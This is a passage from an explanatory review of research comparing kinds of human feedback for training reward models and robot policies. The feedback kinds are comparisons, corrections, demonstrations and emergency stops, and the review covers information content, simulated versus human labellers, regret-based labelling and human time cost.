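A reward model that matched the true reward more closely did not reliably produce a better policy. The Ant policies were mediocre even though the match was close. In Humanoid, where the match was weaker, some policies performed nearly as well as the experts, particularly those trained on demonstrations.

Metz and colleagues also combined all six kinds of feedback by averaging the scores of the six reward models, with and without giving more weight to the more confident ones. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the combination matched the best single kind. In Walker2d it did no better than the average single kind, and sometimes worse. An earlier trial in HalfCheetah suggests that the results depend on which kinds are combined. Every pair without corrections did better than either kind alone, while corrections did worst alone and tended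 to worsen the results of the kinds they were paired with. PPL and the combined loss for edits gained more, but they used the same correction in two ways instead of averaging separate reward models.

The poor results for corrections are weak evidence about how well takeovers work. Metz and colleagues used each correction only as a comparison for training a reward model, whereas HG-DAgger and π*0.6 train the policy on the human's actions. Metz and colleagues also collected all the feedback in advance, so it did not include corrections of the new policies' own mistakes, which takeovers provide.

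The kinds of feedback also differ in effort and information, so 10,000 pieces of one are not equivalent to 10,000 pieces of another. A comparison carries at most one bit of information and a rating from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits, while a simulated description contains an exact number. Descriptions did best, but they are probably the hardest kind of feedback for people to provide. People would find it hard to give an exact number for an average of many joint angles and speeds, and the researchers acknowledge that real descriptions would be difficult to collect.

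### Whether comparisons leave less ambiguity

Larian and colleagues ask a more abstract question: how much could a developer learn from unlimited feedback of one kind? They assume, as in the kitchen example, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each piece of feedback rules out some weights, and the volume of the weights that remain measures the ambiguity. Let $H_{\text{comparison}}$ be the weights that agree with every possible comparison and $H_{\text{correction}}$ those that agree with every possible correction. The researchers prove that

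$$H_{\text{comparison}}\subsetneq H_{\text{correction}}$$

so comparisons leave strictly less ambiguity. The proof has two steps:

1. A correction compares two trajectories with the same starting point. A labeller could compare those two trajectories as well, so comparisons rule out everything that corrections do.
2. A labeller can also compare trajectories with different starting points, such as a trip from the sink and a trip from the door. At least one such comparison rules out weights that no correction can.

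The first step always holds, but the second assumes that the extra comparisons add information. Larian and colleagues exclude tasks where they add none, and note that a task needs at least two starting points for the extra comparisons to help. With one starting point, comparisons and corrections are equally informative. This limits what the result means for chatbots, because labellers normally compare two replies to the same request, which leaves out the comparisons that give this kind of feedback its advantage.

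Even with several starting points, the extra information may not change what the robot does, because the robot can't choose where it starts. If corrections have established how all the routes from each starting point rank, and nothing happens at random, the robot already knows the best route from wherever it is. Knowing the weights more exactly helps when the robot moves to a different kitchen with different routes.

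Collecting feedback in a new environment can also help more than collecting more of it in the first. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous. For instance, no label or correction given in a kitchen without a laptop could reveal how much the owner cares about keeping coffee away from laptops.

"Unlimited" is also a demanding condition. A robot that chooses among four moves at each of ten steps has about a million possible routes from one starting point, and about 550 billion pairs of routes. Comparing every pair, at three seconds each, would take about 52,000 years. Most of these comparisons would be redundant, but the proof doesn't show how much could be learned from the first hundred.

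### Which labels teach the most

To study small amounts of feedback, Larian and colleagues simulated 1 to 20 random queries in a tiny grid world with two features. Demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every number of queries. Comparisons left nearly as little after about 15 queries, while corrections and emergency stops reduced ambiguity slowly and then levelled off. Corrections kept ruling out similar weights because each one pairs two trajectories with the same starting point.

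This ranking depends partly on the alternatives the researchers assumed for each type of feedback. They assumed that a demonstration was better than the alternatives at every step, but that a correction was better only than the robot's original attempt. If they had assumed that a corrected path was also the best available, one correction could have ruled out as much as a demonstration from the same starting point. Under their narrower assumption, one comparison and one correction are equally informative at first, because each cuts the space of possible weights in half unless the two trajectories have identical features.

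Choosing queries at random also puts comparisons at a disadvantage. In a second grid world, which contained lava, emergency stops taught more than randomly chosen comparisons. The stops came just before the robot entered the lava, while two random trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it. People who take over from a robot also give feedback at useful moments, because they usually step in when something seems to be going wrong, whereas labellers need software to find the useful pairs.

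When an algorithm that knew the true reward picked the most informative environments and queries, robots made almost no mistakes in new layouts, whichever kind of feedback they learned from. Comparisons and corrections then needed the same number of environments, about seven on average. A real developer can't pick queries this well because they are still trying to learn the reward, but the result suggests that choosing good examples can matter more than the kind of feedback.

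### How closely simulated labellers resemble people

In both studies, software that knew the right answer gave the feedback. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, tested this substitution for comparisons. A simulated two-legged walker learned to stand, walk or run from 1,000 labelled pairs, collected in ten rounds. In one version, software preferred whichever clip had the higher true reward. In the other, 50 people judged each pair and the majority decided. The last round came after 190,000 training steps. The scores below are averages, with 1 for a policy trained on the true reward:

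| Training period | Labels from | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the last round | People | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Up to the last round | Software | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| After the last round | People | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| After the last round | Software | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Simulated labels predicted the early results well but the final ones badly, at least for standing. Metcalf and colleagues think people could no longer guide the walker once its behaviour was close to the target. One walker that people had taught to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground.

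In the first round, when people and software judged the same clips, the walker learned more from people's labels (a score of 0.87) than from the software's (0.69). People called some pairs a tie, while the software always chose a winner, however small the difference. The researchers suspect that the ties helped.

Agreement did not guarantee good labels. In the first round of the running task, people and software gave the same label only 58% of the time, yet the policies trained on their labels scored 1.01 and 0.96. As training went on, the people agreed with one another more, but their labels became less useful than the software's. For standing and walking, training only on the first-round pairs with the highest agreement gave worse results than training on a random selection of pairs.

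Nobody has run a matching test of the corrections in Metz and colleagues' experiment, and there is reason to expect a larger gap. Their software discarded every correction that did not improve on the original, but in the real takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues studied, people often failed to improve on the robot's action. Human corrections could therefore do even worse in this experiment than the simulated ones did.

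### Training people to label as the software expects

Researchers also usually program simulated labellers to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, which assumes that people judge clips this way. A person might instead judge how good the decisions were. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues use a driving game in which the player loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose a car is five moves from the goal. In one clip, it drives three moves away and collects three coins. In the other, it drives three moves towards the goal and collects none. The first clip has the higher total, 0 against −3, but the second shows better decisions.

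The alternative measure is regret, which adds up what each move cost compared with the best one available:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

$V^*$ is the most that the car can still earn from its position, and $Q^*$ is the most it can earn if it first makes the move in the clip. The detour has a regret of 3 because it lowers the best possible total from 45 to 42, and the direct route has a regret of 0.

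Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's labels follow either regret or the sum of rewards. In one experiment, they taught people to calculate one of these measures, let them practise and then had them label 50 pairs each. Both groups followed the measure they had learned significantly more closely than an untrained group did. Labels from people trained on regret also led to better reward functions, but labels from people trained on sums led to comparatively poor ones, so labels that fit the assumed formula are not always better.

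The training carried over less well to a different game. People who had learned to add up rewards still followed that rule more closely, but training on regret had no significant effect, perhaps because the calculation had tired people. Regret training also had less room to help, because even untrained people's labels fitted regret better than the trained people's labels fitted sums of rewards.

If people naturally judge decisions, then software that compares sums of reward doesn't imitate them accurately. That would also explain why agents learned Enduro better from the Atari contractors, who gave credit for partial progress, than from the real score. The distinction matters less for chatbots, because labellers usually judge a single complete reply.

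### Performance per hour of human time

None of these experiments measures how much a system improves per hour of human time, which is what a developer who pays for feedback needs to know. Metz and colleagues count labels and Larian and colleagues count queries, but neither study had human participants to time. Cai and colleagues recorded how long people controlled the simulated car, but compared takeover methods only with one another. Banerjee and colleagues fixed the budget in dollars, but compared human labels with labels from a model.

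The same number of labels can take very different amounts of time to collect. The Atari contractors needed 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 10,000 comparisons would take 8 to 14 hours. If a correction took 30 seconds, 10,000 corrections would take 83 hours, and the model would have to learn 6 to 10 times as much from each one as from a comparison to justify the extra time. That might be possible if a correction carries ten bits of information, but not if it shows only that the new path is better than the old one.

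The amount of human work also depends on how many people contribute to each label. Metcalf and colleagues trained each policy on 1,000 human labels, each the majority vote of 50 people. One person working at the contractors' pace could provide 1,000 labels in about an hour, but the 50,000 judgements behind these votes took 42 to 69 hours. The study doesn't include a policy trained on one person's labels, which might have done nearly as well with a fiftieth of the work.

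For a direct test, researchers would have the same people teach the same policy, once with comparisons and once with corrections, and count all the time they spent on each. They would also have to measure the results at several points, because the method that does better after one hour could do worse after fifty. The walkers trained on feedback from people, for example, learned as much as those trained on feedback from software in the early rounds and then fell behind.
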